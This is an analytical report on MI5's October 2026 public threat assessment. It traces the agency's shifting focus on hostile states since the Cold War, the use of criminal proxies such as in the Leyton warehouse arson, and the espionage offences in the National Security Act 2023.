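# MI5's October 2026 assessment of a "more contested era" and rising threats from hostile states

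## MI5 and state threats from the Cold War to 2021

On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the Director General of MI5, the United Kingdom's domestic security and counter-intelligence agency, gave the agency's annual public speech on threats to the country at Thames House, its London headquarters. CNN reported his main claims in *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). He said that a "more contested era" had replaced the stability of the years after the Cold War, and that MI5's caseload of threats from foreign states, chiefly Russia, Iran and China, had quadrupled in a decade. He also said that artificial intelligence was "already supercharging" some threats, and that Britain as a whole, not just its security agencies, had to become more resilient.

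MI5's claim of a "more contested era" can be partly checked against the historical record. A parliamentary committee has published figures on how much of MI5's effort went to hostile states in several years from the late 1990s onward, along with much argument about whether it was enough.

### What MI5 does and who oversees it

The Security Service Act 1989 makes MI5, formally the Security Service, responsible for protecting national security, in particular against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, the agents of foreign powers and attempts to overthrow parliamentary democracy. Its purposes also include preventing serious crime and safeguarding the country's economic well-being, according to the Independent Surveillance Review, an inquiry into British surveillance powers. The inquiry also found that the government sets more general priorities for MI5 than for the other intelligence agencies.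 That probably gives MI5's managers a fair amount of choice about which threats to prioritise.

Most of the work is investigation inside the UK. McCallum described it to reporters as "planting microphones in attics" under warrant and meeting informants, according to the BBC's *New MI5 chief says UK facing 'nasty mix' of threats* (2020). To bug a room, MI5 has to explain to a Secretary of State and a senior judge why the intrusion is necessary and proportionate, as McCallum said in MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021).

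MI6, formally the Secret Intelligence Service, recruits human sources abroad. GCHQ intercepts communications and hacks into computers for intelligence. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, is the UK's technical authority on defending networks. MI5 officers cannot arrest anyone, so cases heading for court need the police. The regional counter-terrorism units handle state threat cases as well as terrorist ones.

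The main outside check on MI5 is the Intelligence and Security Committee, nine members of the two Houses of Parliament who see highly classified material. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, the Houses appoint them, and they elect their own chair. The Committee's *Russia* (2020) sets out these rules and is also the best public source on how MI5 has divided its effort. Before the Committee publishes a report, the agencies can ask it to remove passages that would reveal targets, methods or sources, and it prints asterisks where it agrees. In *Russia*, asterisks replace the most recent figures, so the report gives the share of MI5's work that concerned hostile states in 2008 but not the share when the Committee was writing.

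Lord Beamish chaired the Intelligence and Security Committee in December 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). The Committee has nine full-time staff and a budget of £1.4 million, and has argued that cuts to both prevent it from doing the job Parliament gave it, Asia Pacific Security Magazine reported. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner also oversees the use of surveillance powers, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints against the agencies. MI5's *News and Speeches* includes McCallum's March 2026 public statement on one of those complaints, Beth v the Security Service.

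McCallum's predecessor gave the first on-camera public speech by a head of MI5 in October 2017, according to MI5's *Director General Andrew Parker* (2017). In 2021 McCallum said he favoured openness because the threats increasingly affect ordinary people, who deserve to know what shapes MI5's priorities, and because an agency finds it easier to recruit when people know something about it. The speeches are only loosely annual. The 2024 update was the first since 2022, as The Week's *What are the main security threats facing the UK?* pointed out. McCallum has also used them to make requests. In 2021 he wanted a new espionage law, and he wanted technology companies to hand over encrypted messages when served with a warrant. He runs an organisation that needs money, recruits and legal powers, and he chooses which facts to declassify, though this doesn't make the speeches wrong.

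### Terms and probabilities

State threats are covert hostile acts by or for foreign governments: espionage, sabotage, political interference, cyber-attacks and violence. Older official documents and the Committee's figures use the term "hostile state activity" instead. MI5's caseload, the volume of work it has open, rises when foreign states do more, but also when MI5 looks harder or pursues leads it would once have dropped.

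Hybrid warfare means hostile acts kept below the level that would bring an open military response, such as setting fire to a warehouse rather than firing a missile at it. In October 2026 McCallum accused Russia of escalating hybrid warfare while staying under the threshold for a direct NATO response, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). Russia denies involvement in hostile acts in Britain, and Iran rejects similar accusations.

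A proxy is a person or group, often criminal, that acts for a state without being its official. Proxies make state threats harder to count, because an arson by a hired criminal looks like any other arson until someone finds out who paid for it. States were using proxies before the 2020s. GCHQ told the Committee, for an inquiry that ended in 2019, that Russian intelligence and organised crime had a "symbiotic relationship", and the Committee reported that Russia used criminal groups to supplement its skills in cyber-attack.

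British intelligence analysts also use ordinary words of likelihood in a fixed sense. The government's probability yardstick ties each term to a range:

| Term | Approximate probability |
| --- | --- |
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

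The yardstick governs formal assessments, and a minister or Director General may use the same words more loosely in speech. It also doesn't specify a time period. McCallum said in October 2026 that a terrorist attack was "highly likely", which would mean 80 to 90 per cent on the yardstick. But the phrase as CNN quoted it gives no period, and the chance of an attack within a month is very different from the chance within three years.

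### Spies, then terrorists, then spies again

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union was the chief target of Britain's security agencies, according to The Conversation's *Russia report intelligence expert explains how UK ignored growing threat*. Soviet intelligence officers worked in London under cover as diplomats and trade officials. One of them, Oleg Lyalin, defected in 1971. His department of the KGB, the Soviet security service, prepared sabotage for use in a crisis. The British government responded by expelling or barring 105 Soviet officials. In 1978 an assassin, probably working for communist Bulgaria, murdered the exiled writer Georgi Markov in London with a poisoned pellet.

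At the height of the Cold War, GCHQ devoted 70% of its effort to the Soviet bloc. The share devoted to Russia was 16% by 2000 and 4% by 2006. The Committee's figures for MI5 start in the late 1990s, when Western governments were hoping to make Russia a partner and MI5 had already taken on a large role against Irish republican terrorism.

| Year | Share of MI5's effort on hostile states | Context |
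| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 1990s | about 20% | Belfast Agreement, 1998 |
| 2001/02 | 16% | Attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 2003/04 | 10.7% | Invasion of Iraq, 2003 |
| 2008/09 | 3% | Two years after the Litvinenko murder |
| 2013/14 | 14.5% | Russia annexes Crimea, March 2014 |
| 2018/19 | 13% | The year after the Salisbury poisoning |

All but the last row come from the Russia report. The 2018/19 figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *What we just learned about British intelligence*, which took it from a parliamentary report. That year, Islamist terrorism accounted for 67% of MI5's effort and terrorism related to Northern Ireland for 20%. The percentages in the table cover all hostile states, including China and Iran as well as Russia. MI5 was growing fast, so the number of staff working on hostile states fell less steeply than the percentages, but it still fell. If MI5 had doubled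 in size between 2001/02 and 2008/09, a drop from 16% to 3% would have left it with well under half as many staff on hostile states.

In its annual report for 2001–02, the Committee warned that moving resources to counter-terrorism was opening gaps in intelligence elsewhere. The government replied that it was confident no unacceptable risks had been or would be taken. A year later the Committee thought the gaps had widened, and in 2003–04 it wrote that "significant risks are inevitably being taken in the area of counter-espionage". The London bombings of July 2005 killed 52 people. In 2006–07 MI5 devoted 92% of its effort to counter-terrorism and 8% to all its other work.

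In November 2006 two men fatally poisoned Alexander Litvinenko with radioactive polonium in a London hotel. Litvinenko, a former officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, had settled in London and become a critic of Vladimir Putin. A British public inquiry later concluded that the two men had probably acted under the direction of the FSB. The Committee treats the murder as the moment when Russia went "from potential partner to established threat". MI5 did not increase its effort in response, and the lowest figure in the table comes two years after the killing. In 2011 the Prime Minister went to Moscow hoping to rebuild relations.

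The second attack came on 4 March 2018 in Salisbury, a city in southern England. The targets were Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. The attackers used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, which the British government said they had smeared on Skripal's front door. Both Skripals survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with them, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that held the poison. The government blamed officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Twenty-nine countries and NATO expelled 153 Russian intelligence officers and diplomats between them. According to the Committee, early in the investigation GRU hackers sent deceptive emails to the Foreign Office and the government's defence laboratory to try to break into their systems.

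MI5 told the Committee that it had kept some of the staff who "surged towards hostile state work after Salisbury", even though it was suspending more counter-terrorism investigations than it wanted to. Yet the share for hostile state work was 13% in 2018/19, slightly lower than in 2013/14, although the two figures come from different reports and may not count the same things. A larger MI5 could have assigned more people to hostile states without the share rising, and the terrorist attacks of 2017 had greatly increased the demand for counter-terrorism work.

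The Committee asked whether the agencies had taken their "eye off the ball". *The ISC’s Russia Report Offers More Critiques of the Intelligence Community*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls this a loaded question. The agency heads all rejected the charge. MI5 said that the terrorist threat in the mid-2000s had been so large that "we haven't yet found the edges of this problem". MI6 said that its appetite for work on Russia had risen and fallen, and GCHQ said that it had maintained its core capabilities and built on them after Crimea. The Committee accepted much of this and called the priority given to terrorism after 2005 understandable. It was harder on ministers and policy departments, which had welcomed Russian money into London, and concluded that until recently the government had "badly underestimated the Russian threat".

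MI5's defence is convincing for 2006, a year after the bombings. It is weaker for the whole period from 2001, because the Committee had warned about counter-espionage before the bombings and the government had told it not to worry.

In its Russia report, the Committee thought that the recent increases in work on Russia were "not (or not only)" a response to a growing threat, and that the agencies were partly catching up after years of neglect. MI5 was still rebuilding in the mid-2010s, so some of the fourfold growth in its caseload since then may reflect that rebuilding.

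In October 2026 McCallum told his audience that they might be surprised to learn that MI5 was devoting more resources to state threats than it had during the Cold War. But MI5 had already told the Committee that it had slightly more staff working on Russia in 2013/14 than during the Cold War. The measures differ, since the earlier one counts staff working on a single country and the later one covers resources for all hostile states. Still, MI5 had passed a similar level more than a decade earlier, when hostile states took up about a seventh of its work.

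### In what sense the years after 1991 were stable

"Stability" describes this period poorly if one considers the deaths from terrorism. The Provisional IRA bombed London's Docklands and the centre of Manchester in 1996. A splinter group killed 29 people at Omagh in August 1998, four months after the Belfast Agreement set out the terms of peace in Northern Ireland. Bombings followed in 2005, and five attacks in London and Manchester killed 36 people in 2017, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee (2021). Northern Ireland never became peaceful enough for MI5 to end its work there. In a statement defending its use of bulk data, MI5 counted 16 attacks by dissident republicans in 2015, and another in 2016 that led to the death of a prison officer, Adrian Ismay. MI5 still devoted more effort to Northern Ireland than to all hostile states combined in 2018/19.

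McCallum spent his first ten years at MI5 working on terrorism related to Northern Ireland, according to HSToday, an American security news site. In an October 2024 speech, covered in the Jersey Evening Post's *MI5 ‘alive’ to risk Middle East tensions pose to terror threat*, he described the first twenty years of his career as crammed with terrorist threats. His 2026 speech also included a break in the middle of the stable years, when he recalled the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a seismic shock that changed the world, as reported by Foght (2026) in *Britisk spionchef med dyster advarsel*.

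So McCallum must mean something narrower by stability. In an interview recording that the *Times* obtained in 2024, he said Britain had enjoyed a "20- to 30-year holiday" from serious conflict between large and sophisticated states. The remark appears in MCAC's *MI5 forced to ‘pare back’ counter-terrorism work due to rogue states* (2024), a press item that an intelligence-sharing centre in Maryland circulated. It makes fairly clear that he means stability in relations between the major powers, during which people in Britain could still be in considerable danger from bombs.

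The narrower claim is much better supported, but its dates are imprecise. A holiday of 20 to 30 years beginning in 1991 ends between 2011 and 2021. The Committee dates the failure of the partnership with Russia to the mid-2000s, which makes the holiday about fifteen years long, followed by a decade or more in which officials were reluctant to admit that it was over.

An agency that devotes 3% of its effort to hostile states will find few spies even if there are many. The apparent lull in hostile state activity in the 2000s may therefore have been partly real and partly a result of not looking, and the public record can't show how much was due to each. In 2017 BuzzFeed News published an investigation into 14 deaths in the UK of Russian business figures and British people linked to them. The Committee took evidence on those allegations, but it is redacted in the published report.

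### The speeches of 2020 and 2021

McCallum became Director General in April 2020 and gave his first public address on 14 October that year. He said the threats from Russia, China, Iran and others were "growing in severity and in complexity" while terrorist threats persisted at scale, and called the combination a "nasty mix". The state threats he described went beyond stolen secrets to include assassination, for which he cited the recent poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and threats to the economy, academic research, infrastructure and democracy. He said nobody should want either hidden foreign influence or MI5 as the judge of political fairness. HSToday also quotes him warning against making the country's adversaries "ten feet tall".

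Terrorism was still MI5's top concern in 2020. MI5 and the police had disrupted 27 late-stage attack plots since 2017, eight of them by right-wing extremists. Among states, McCallum compared Russia to bad weather and China to climate change, the larger problem in the long run. Artificial intelligence was also discussed, mostly as a help to MI5. The BBC reported that it could find a photograph of a gun in terabytes of seized data while the police still had a suspect in custody, translate documents, and review hours of footage of a door that rarely opened.

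McCallum changed the order in his next speech, on 14 July 2021, discussing state threats before terrorism, although Islamist terrorism was still MI5's largest operational mission. He opened with the Integrated Review, the government's March 2021 survey of foreign, defence and security policy, which had described "an increasingly contested world" and the importance of national resilience. The two main themes of the 2026 speech had therefore appeared in government policy five years earlier, in nearly the same words.

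Much of McCallum's 2021 speech explained why the public should care what foreign spies do. He began with threats to life. Some states were prepared to come to Britain to kill, as at Salisbury, and others lured their opponents abroad, where they could seize or harm them. He then described cyber-attacks that can shut a hospital, and the theft of research from universities and companies. MI5 had seen more than 10,000 disguised approaches by foreign spies to people in the UK through professional networking sites. The number is large but hard to interpret, because McCallum didn't say what period it covered or how many of the approaches succeeded. He was more restrained about disinformation than many politicians were at the time, and said that foreign spies were not behind most of the false information in circulation.

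He deliberately spent little time on which countries were responsible, because much of the defence is the same whoever attacks. He named Russia, China and Iran, the same three he would name in 2026.

In 2021, Britain still relied on the Official Secrets Act 1911 for espionage cases. Parliament had passed it after MI5's founder, Vernon Kell, complained that spies were hard to prosecute. McCallum pointed out in his speech that it was not a crime to be an undeclared foreign intelligence agent in the UK, or to hold a position of influence there while secretly paid by a foreign state. The government was then consulting on a bill to change this, which became the National Security Act 2023.

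## 2022 to 2025: expelled spies, hired criminals and a new law

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, while ministers were still preparing the new espionage bill. European governments then expelled Russian diplomats on a scale that McCallum later said went well beyond all historical precedent. MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022) put the number expelled across Europe that year at more than 600, of whom MI5 judged over 400 to be spies. By October 2024 the European total had passed 750, and MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives latest threat update* (2024) described the great majority of them as spies. Britain had already expelled 23 Russian intelligence officers in 2018, after the Salisbury poisoning.

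### From the embassy to the messaging app

An intelligence officer who works in an embassy has a secure office, a plausible reason to meet officials and business people, and diplomatic immunity. Under the Vienna Convention of 1961, the host country can't arrest or prosecute an accredited diplomat unless the sending state waives that immunity, so in practice it can only send the person home. Governments tolerated much of the spying from embassies during the Cold War and for most of the period since. Britain's expulsion of Maxim Elovik, the Russian defence attaché, in May 2024 showed a change, according to The Cipher Brief, an American news site on intelligence. The government accused him of no particular act, only of belonging to the Russian intelligence apparatus in the country. McCallum said in October 2024 that the last remaining Russian military intelligence officer had left the UK.

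Britain also refused visas to stop Russia from replacing the spies it had expelled. In November 2022 McCallum said Britain had refused over 100 Russian diplomatic visa applications on national security grounds since the 2018 expulsions. That figure counts applications, so someone who applied twice may be counted twice.

In Europe, the Russian services still wanted to watch exiles and destroy supplies bound for Ukraine, but they had lost many of the trained people who could have organised this. In his October 2025 speech, reprinted in Hull and Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025), McCallum said they find replacements on social media, instruct them through encrypted apps and offer to pay them in cryptocurrency. The recruits may never meet a Russian or learn who is paying.

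A petty criminal recruited by message usually lacks a trained officer's ability to spot surveillance and judge when to abandon a job. Proxies also have no immunity, so police can arrest them. But the sponsor can approach hundreds of people at little cost and lose most of them without losing anyone it trained. McCallum warned would-be recruits that they would be "disposable", might never be paid and would not feature in a prisoner exchange. The sponsor can also deny involvement more easily, since police who catch an arsonist may be able to trace his orders only to an account name. China, Russia and Iran deny the British accusations, according to Al-Monitor's *UK facing growing threat from Russia, Iran, and terrorists, MI5 chief says* (2025).

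Russian attacks across Europe nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, according to a new database used in *Russia's Shadow War Against the West*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. The database covers more than arson by hired criminals, since it includes electronic attacks and damage by ships' anchors. Isabella Sutherland, writing for the think tank ITSS Verona, gives a narrower figure of more than 150 arson and explosive plots linked to Russia between February 2022 and February 2026. Russian nationals carried out very few of them.

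McCallum presented the proxies as a consequence of the expulsions, which is probably true in part, but his main example fits that explanation badly. In May 2025 a judge in London jailed six Bulgarians, for a combined fifty years, for spying for Russia in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. They had followed journalists and dissidents, and had watched an American base in Germany where they believed Ukrainian soldiers were training. But the conspiracy had begun in 2020, about eighteen months before the invasion, and their leader, Orlin Roussev, was an old contact of Jan Marsalek, the fugitive Austrian businessman who gave him his orders, rather than a stranger recruited online. Iran also hires criminals, from international drug traffickers to what McCallum called "low-level crooks", although its embassies had not faced expulsions on this scale. Sutherland lists the expulsions as one of several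 interacting causes. They probably sped up a method that was already in use and that messaging apps had made much cheaper.

### The Leyton warehouse fire

Dylan Earl, a drug dealer of about twenty from Leicestershire, followed pro-Russian channels on the messaging app Telegram. One channel had links to the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force that Britain had banned as a terrorist organisation in 2023. The channel invited sympathisers in Europe to make contact through an account called Privet Bot ("privet" is Russian for "hi"). Earl wrote to the account and offered his services.

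The target was a warehouse on an industrial estate in Leyton, east London, that held supplies for Ukraine, including satellite internet equipment. Earl did not go there himself. He and Jake Reeves, from south London, recruited Nii Mensah, Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena for the job. On the night of 20 March 2024 the group drove to the estate and set the building alight with petrol, and Mensah filmed the fire on his phone. About 60 firefighters put it out, and the damage came to around £1 million.

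Earl's handler was reluctant to pay him and complained that Earl had gone ahead without approval. The two then discussed a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair owned by Evgeny Chichvarkin, a Russian exile and critic of Putin. They also talked about kidnapping him. Police arrested Earl about three weeks after the fire, before any of this could happen, and found the conversations on his phone.

Earl and Reeves were the first people charged under the National Security Act 2023. *First charges under the new National Security Act 2023*, a note by the law firm JD Spicer, lists the initial charges as assisting a foreign intelligence service and agreeing to accept a material benefit from one. Earl eventually pleaded guilty to aggravated arson and, under the new law, to preparing for further acts. Reeves admitted aggravated arson and agreeing to accept the benefit. In July 2025 a jury at the Old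 Bailey convicted the other three of aggravated arson. The prosecution did not have to prove a link to Russia in their case, because burning down an occupied industrial estate is a crime regardless of who paid for it. In October the judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in prison, Reeves to 12, and the rest to between seven and nine.

Someone in or near the Russian state caused a million pounds' worth of damage in London for very little money. Five men went to prison for it, but the person behind Privet Bot did not. British officials said that Wagner had ordered the attack, and the messages made that public, which a quiet expulsion would not have done. Chatham House's *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (2026) reaches a similar view of prosecuting hackers. States can pursue identifiable individuals even when they can't prove Russia's responsibility, but such responses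 have brought tactical successes without seriously weakening the organisations behind the attacks.

### Why the old espionage law failed

Under the Official Secrets Act 1911, prosecutors in an espionage case had to show that the information was useful, or intended to be useful, to "an enemy". In 1911 most people would have taken that to mean Germany. A century later, Britain traded heavily with some of the states that spied on it most, and it had secrets that allies would have liked to buy.

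*State link*, a government factsheet on the new law, gives the example of Daniel Houghton, a British-Dutch national who had worked for the British government. In 2010 he tried to sell secret files, including details that identified intelligence staff, to the Dutch intelligence service for £900,000. The Dutch tipped off the British, who arrested him as he handed the material over. Prosecutors couldn't use the 1911 offence because the Netherlands was an ally.

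Where the 1911 Act didn't fit, prosecutors used other laws. In December 2023 a court jailed Magomed-Husejn Dovtaev for carrying out reconnaissance on the London offices of Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster critical of the Iranian government. He had acted for Iran's benefit but was charged under the Terrorism Act 2000. In *State Threats Legislation in 2024*, the first official review of the new law, Jonathan Hall (2025) calls the older practice "make-do-and-mend". Hall is the barrister the Home Secretary appointed to report to Parliament on how the authorities use their powers against state threats.

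The 1911 Act's most damaging failure came after Parliament had replaced it. In April 2024 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) authorised charges against Christopher Cash, a parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, a teacher who had worked in China, for passing prejudicial information to the Chinese state. Both denied it. The alleged conduct ran from the end of 2021 to February 2023, before the new offences came into force on 20 December 2023. Prosecutors therefore had to use the old Act and prove that China counted as an enemy.

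A few months after the charges, the Court of Appeal ruled in the case of the six Bulgarians that an "enemy" could be any state that posed a threat to national security at the time of the offence, not only a country at war with Britain. This helped the prosecutors of the Bulgarians, since officials would readily describe Russia that way. In the China case, someone from the government now had to testify that China had been such a threat in 2022. Officials supplied several witness statements about Chinese spying but stopped short of describing China in those terms, as Counsel's *Defending Britain from Beijing* explains. In September 2025, weeks before the trial, the prosecution dropped the charges.

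The government was oddly reticent in court compared with the head of MI5 in public. In November 2022, during the period the charges covered, McCallum said that the Chinese Communist Party's activities posed "the most game-changing strategic challenge to the UK" and spoke of a threat to national and economic security. But a speech by the Director General isn't a statement of government policy from a witness whom the defence can cross-examine. Ministers blamed the outdated law and the previous government's cautious policy on China. Their critics thought the statements officials provided would have been enough for a jury. In October 2025 McCallum told reporters that the outcome had frustrated him and that Chinese state actors presented a threat to national security every day, a remark that the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* also covers.

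### What prosecutors must prove now

The word "enemy" does not appear in the new espionage offences. Most of them depend instead on a "foreign power condition", which any foreign state can satisfy, friendly or not. These are the main offences:

| Offence | Core of the offence | Foreign power condition? | Maximum sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obtaining or disclosing protected information | Handling restricted information for a purpose prejudicial to the UK | Yes | Life |
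| Obtaining or disclosing trade secrets | Taking or passing on commercially valuable secrets without authority | Yes | 14 years |
| Assisting a foreign intelligence service | Conduct meant or likely to give it material help with UK-related activities | No | 14 years |
| Entering a prohibited place | Entering, approaching or filming a defence or intelligence site for a prejudicial purpose | No | 14 years |
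| Sabotage | Damaging property, systems or other assets for a prejudicial purpose | Yes | Life |
| Foreign interference | Using crime, coercion or deception to interfere with, for example, an election or someone's rights | Yes | 14 years |
| Taking a benefit from a foreign intelligence service | Accepting, or agreeing to accept, money or another benefit | No | 14 years |
| Preparatory conduct | Preparing for certain of these offences, or for serious violence linked to a foreign power | Depends on the act prepared | Life |

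The condition can be met in two ways. The first is to act "for or on behalf of a foreign power", which covers acts that a foreign power orders, pays for, helps with or agrees to. The link may run through a chain of companies or other go-betweens, and general instructions are enough, so prosecutors needn't find a message ordering a specific arson attack. They must also prove that the defendant knew of the link or, given what else they knew, ought reasonably to have known. A proxy who takes cryptocurrency from a stranger to photograph a dissident's house therefore can't avoid liability simply by not asking who the stranger works for.

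In the second, nobody has given the person a task. They need only intend their conduct to benefit a foreign power, and under section 31 of the *National Security Act 2023* prosecutors don't have to say which one. A disillusioned official who copies files in the hope of finding a buyer would qualify, as Houghton would have. So would someone who is sure that a foreign state will benefit but cares only about the money. Hall points out that this route also makes attribution less of a problem. It is difficult to prove that a particular government secretly ordered something, especially if that government is chaotic, corrupt or happy to let "patriotic" volunteers act on their own. A defendant may even think he is helping one state when his handler works for another. But Hall doesn't think that Russia merely tolerating a gang of hackers on its territory would amount to agreement.

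When sentencing ordinary crimes such as arson or assault, a judge who finds the condition met must treat the offence as more serious. The offence of preparatory conduct lets police step in early, and it applies even when somebody else is to carry out the final act, as Solicitors Journal's *In defence of the realm* notes. It therefore fits people like Earl, who arranged things from a distance.

The new Act might have saved the case against Cash and Berry by removing the argument over whether China was an enemy. But for the offence of disclosing protected information, prosecutors must still show a purpose prejudicial to the "safety or interests" of the UK. Since a 1964 case about anti-nuclear protesters, the courts have understood that phrase to mean the objects of state policy as the government defines them. A government reluctant to spell out its policy towards China could therefore still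 make the offence difficult to prove. Assisting a foreign intelligence service looks like a more promising charge. The current text of the *National Security Act 2023* requires prosecutors to show prejudice to the UK only where the service's activities take place abroad. For activities inside the country, material help is enough. Prosecutors would still have to convince a jury that the person receiving the information worked for an intelligence service, and the best evidence of that is often secret.

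The law's breadth helps prosecutors but worries Hall. Campaign groups that take grants from foreign governments, journalists who argue for arming Ukraine, and émigrés who promote the interests of countries they love could all meet the foreign power condition without doing anything wrong, since it is only one ingredient of an offence. The main safeguard is that the Attorney General must consent to prosecutions for all but the most minor offences. In Hall's experience of terrorism law, this discretion generally works well, but he adds that it offers limited comfort to someone who wants to know whether their conduct is legal. He also expects the law to catch a fair number of "oddballs" and inadequate people, and says the authorities should not punish them too harshly in their eagerness to expose a foreign state.

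The government publishes detailed quarterly statistics on arrests and prosecutions under terrorism law, but it published no equivalent for state threats. Officials told Hall they were nervous about revealing Britain's capabilities to its adversaries, and he recommended that the Home Secretary at least set a date for publishing official figures. Without them, the public had to rely largely on the numbers in McCallum's speeches.

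### The speeches of 2022, 2024 and 2025

| Speech | Figure | What it counts | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022 | Over 100 | Russian diplomatic visa applications refused on national security grounds | Since the 2018 expulsions |
| November 2022 | At least 10 | Potential Iranian threats to kidnap or kill British or UK-based people | January to November 2022 |
| October 2024 | 20 | Potentially lethal Iran-backed plots to which MI5 and the police responded | Since January 2022 |
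| October 2024 | Up 48% | State threat investigations that MI5 was running | One year |
| October 2025 | Up 35% | Individuals under MI5 investigation for involvement in state threats | One year |
| October 2025 | More than 20 | Potentially lethal Iran-backed plots that MI5 tracked | One year |

The two percentages can't be multiplied to show that the work doubled in two years, because the 2024 figure is for investigations and the 2025 figure is for people. One investigation might concern a lone volunteer or a team of six, so either number can rise much faster than the other. McCallum gave no starting total for either. What such growth means for the threat itself is discussed with the fuller set of figures he gave in 2026.

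The Iranian numbers are closer to a running count, and they did not rise steadily. Iran stepped up its activity abroad after Mahsa Amini died in the custody of its morality police in September 2022 and protests spread across the country. But if the ten threats of 2022 are among the twenty plots McCallum reported in October 2024, only about ten more had come to light in almost two years, a slower rate than in 2022. ABC News' *MI5 spy chief says Russia and Iran are behind a 'staggering' rise* reported the 2024 speech as a warning of a "staggering rise" in assassination attempts by Russia and Iran, but the Iranian count alone does not support that description. The pace appears to have picked up in the next twelve months, with more than twenty plots. The wording also changed, from plots that MI5 and the police had "responded to" to plots that MI5 had "tracked", and the 2025 speech did not say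 that every target was in Britain. A change in wording could account for a few of the extra plots but hardly for a rise this steep.

McCallum spoke about China more guardedly over time. In 2022 he compared hostile states to football teams. In his comparison, Russia elbowed its opponents in the face, Iran would let people support only one team, and the Chinese authorities were trying to rewrite the rulebook and buy the league. By 2024 he said that "China is different", because trade with it supports British growth, and that the big choices were for ministers. In 2025 he argued that security alone gave Britain good reasons to keep up a substantive relationship with Beijing, and added that MI5 had intervened against a Chinese threat the previous week.

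MI5's work on state threats had to compete with counter-terrorism for staff. In October 2024 McCallum said that deciding how to divide MI5's finite capacity was harder than at any time he could recall, and Semafor's *MI5 warns uk intelligence agency stretched by growing threats* quotes him on the "uncomfortable life" of choosing what "we just can't get to". He was blunter in his interview about the "20- to 30-year holiday" with Simon Case, the outgoing head of the civil service. The interview leaked that December, and Corbett (2024), in *MI5 forced to ‘pare back’ counter-terror focus due to hostile states*, quotes him as saying that MI5 had had to ask itself "how could we pare back a bit" on counter-terrorism to be ready for threats from states. Headlines mostly left out "a bit". He was describing the share of capacity that MI5 devotes to terrorism and did not say that the terrorist threat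 had shrunk. Ten months later MI5 was running near-record numbers of terrorism investigations. He said these tended to be narrower than in the past and to focus on individuals and small groups, which may explain how MI5 could run so many while moving staff to other work.

In 2022 McCallum called rising state threats a huge challenge, but said stopping terrorist plots was "still the first thing the British public expects of us". In 2025 he described state threats as a second menace "of equal or even greater scale".

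McCallum also said in that 2025 speech that "we are in a new era", and CNN reported the 2026 speech under almost the same phrase, a "new era of national security". He had already spoken in 2022 of "an era of renewed contest between democracies and autocracies" and in 2024 of "the more contested world we now live in". He said in 2022 that MI5 was responding to state threats with "the biggest shifts in a generation", and in 2025 that it was making the biggest shifts in its mission since 9/11.

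## Russia and Iran in 2026: sabotage and plots against military sites

By the autumn of 2026, McCallum could cite incidents more serious than the Leyton warehouse fire. Someone had tried to blow up a Ukrainian cargo plane at a German airport, and police had found petrol in three vans at an air base in Gloucestershire. But the public evidence linking these acts to Russia or Iran was weaker than in the Leyton case, where Earl pleaded guilty and his messages came out in court. Most of it was statements by governments, which have intelligence they can't publish but also their own reasons to blame an adversary.

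| Case | State blamed | Basis for the link, as last reported before the speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber-attack on Polish energy sites | Russia | Technical analysis and Polish government statements |
| Explosive drone at Leipzig/Halle airport | Russia | German government statement, citing forensics and intelligence |
| Alleged plan against drone factories in Swindon | Russia | Criminal charges, which the defendant denied to police |
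| Vahid Aberi, Liverpool | Iran | Criminal charge |
| Arson and sabotage at Jewish sites in Britain | Iran | British government statements |
| Petrol-laden vans at RAF Fairford | Iran | Statement by the Prime Minister, with seven suspects on bail |

### Russia as "aggressor number one"

McCallum called Russia "aggressor number one" and said it was stepping up hybrid warfare against countries that support Ukraine. According to *Глава MI5 назвав Росію «агресором №1» і попередив про іранські загрози* (2026), a Ukrainian news digest from h.ua, he cited sabotage, cyber-attacks and bomb threats, with examples from Poland and Germany. He also agreed with other European services that Russian tactics were close to escalating into conventional conflict.

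The Polish example was most likely the attack of 29 December 2025 on more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplied heat to almost half a million people. Nobody lost heat or power. At the farms, the hackers got in through internet-facing firewalls that required only a password. They then corrupted the built-in software of the controllers that pass data and commands between a farm and the grid operator. The operators lost remote contact with the farms, which kept generating power. At the heating plant, the hackers had been inside the network for months, but security software blocked the program they tried to use to wipe its computers.

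Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, blamed groups tied to the Russian services. Specialists who examined the attack also pointed to Russia but disagreed about which service was responsible. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, matched the hackers' infrastructure to a group that Western governments associate with the FSB. ESET, a Slovak security company, thought with medium confidence that the wiping program resembled the work of Sandworm, a GRU unit that had cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine a decade earlier. The disagreement barely weakens the case against Russia, since both suspects work for the Russian state. But it shows that such analysis is far from identifying the individual hackers, as a criminal court would require.

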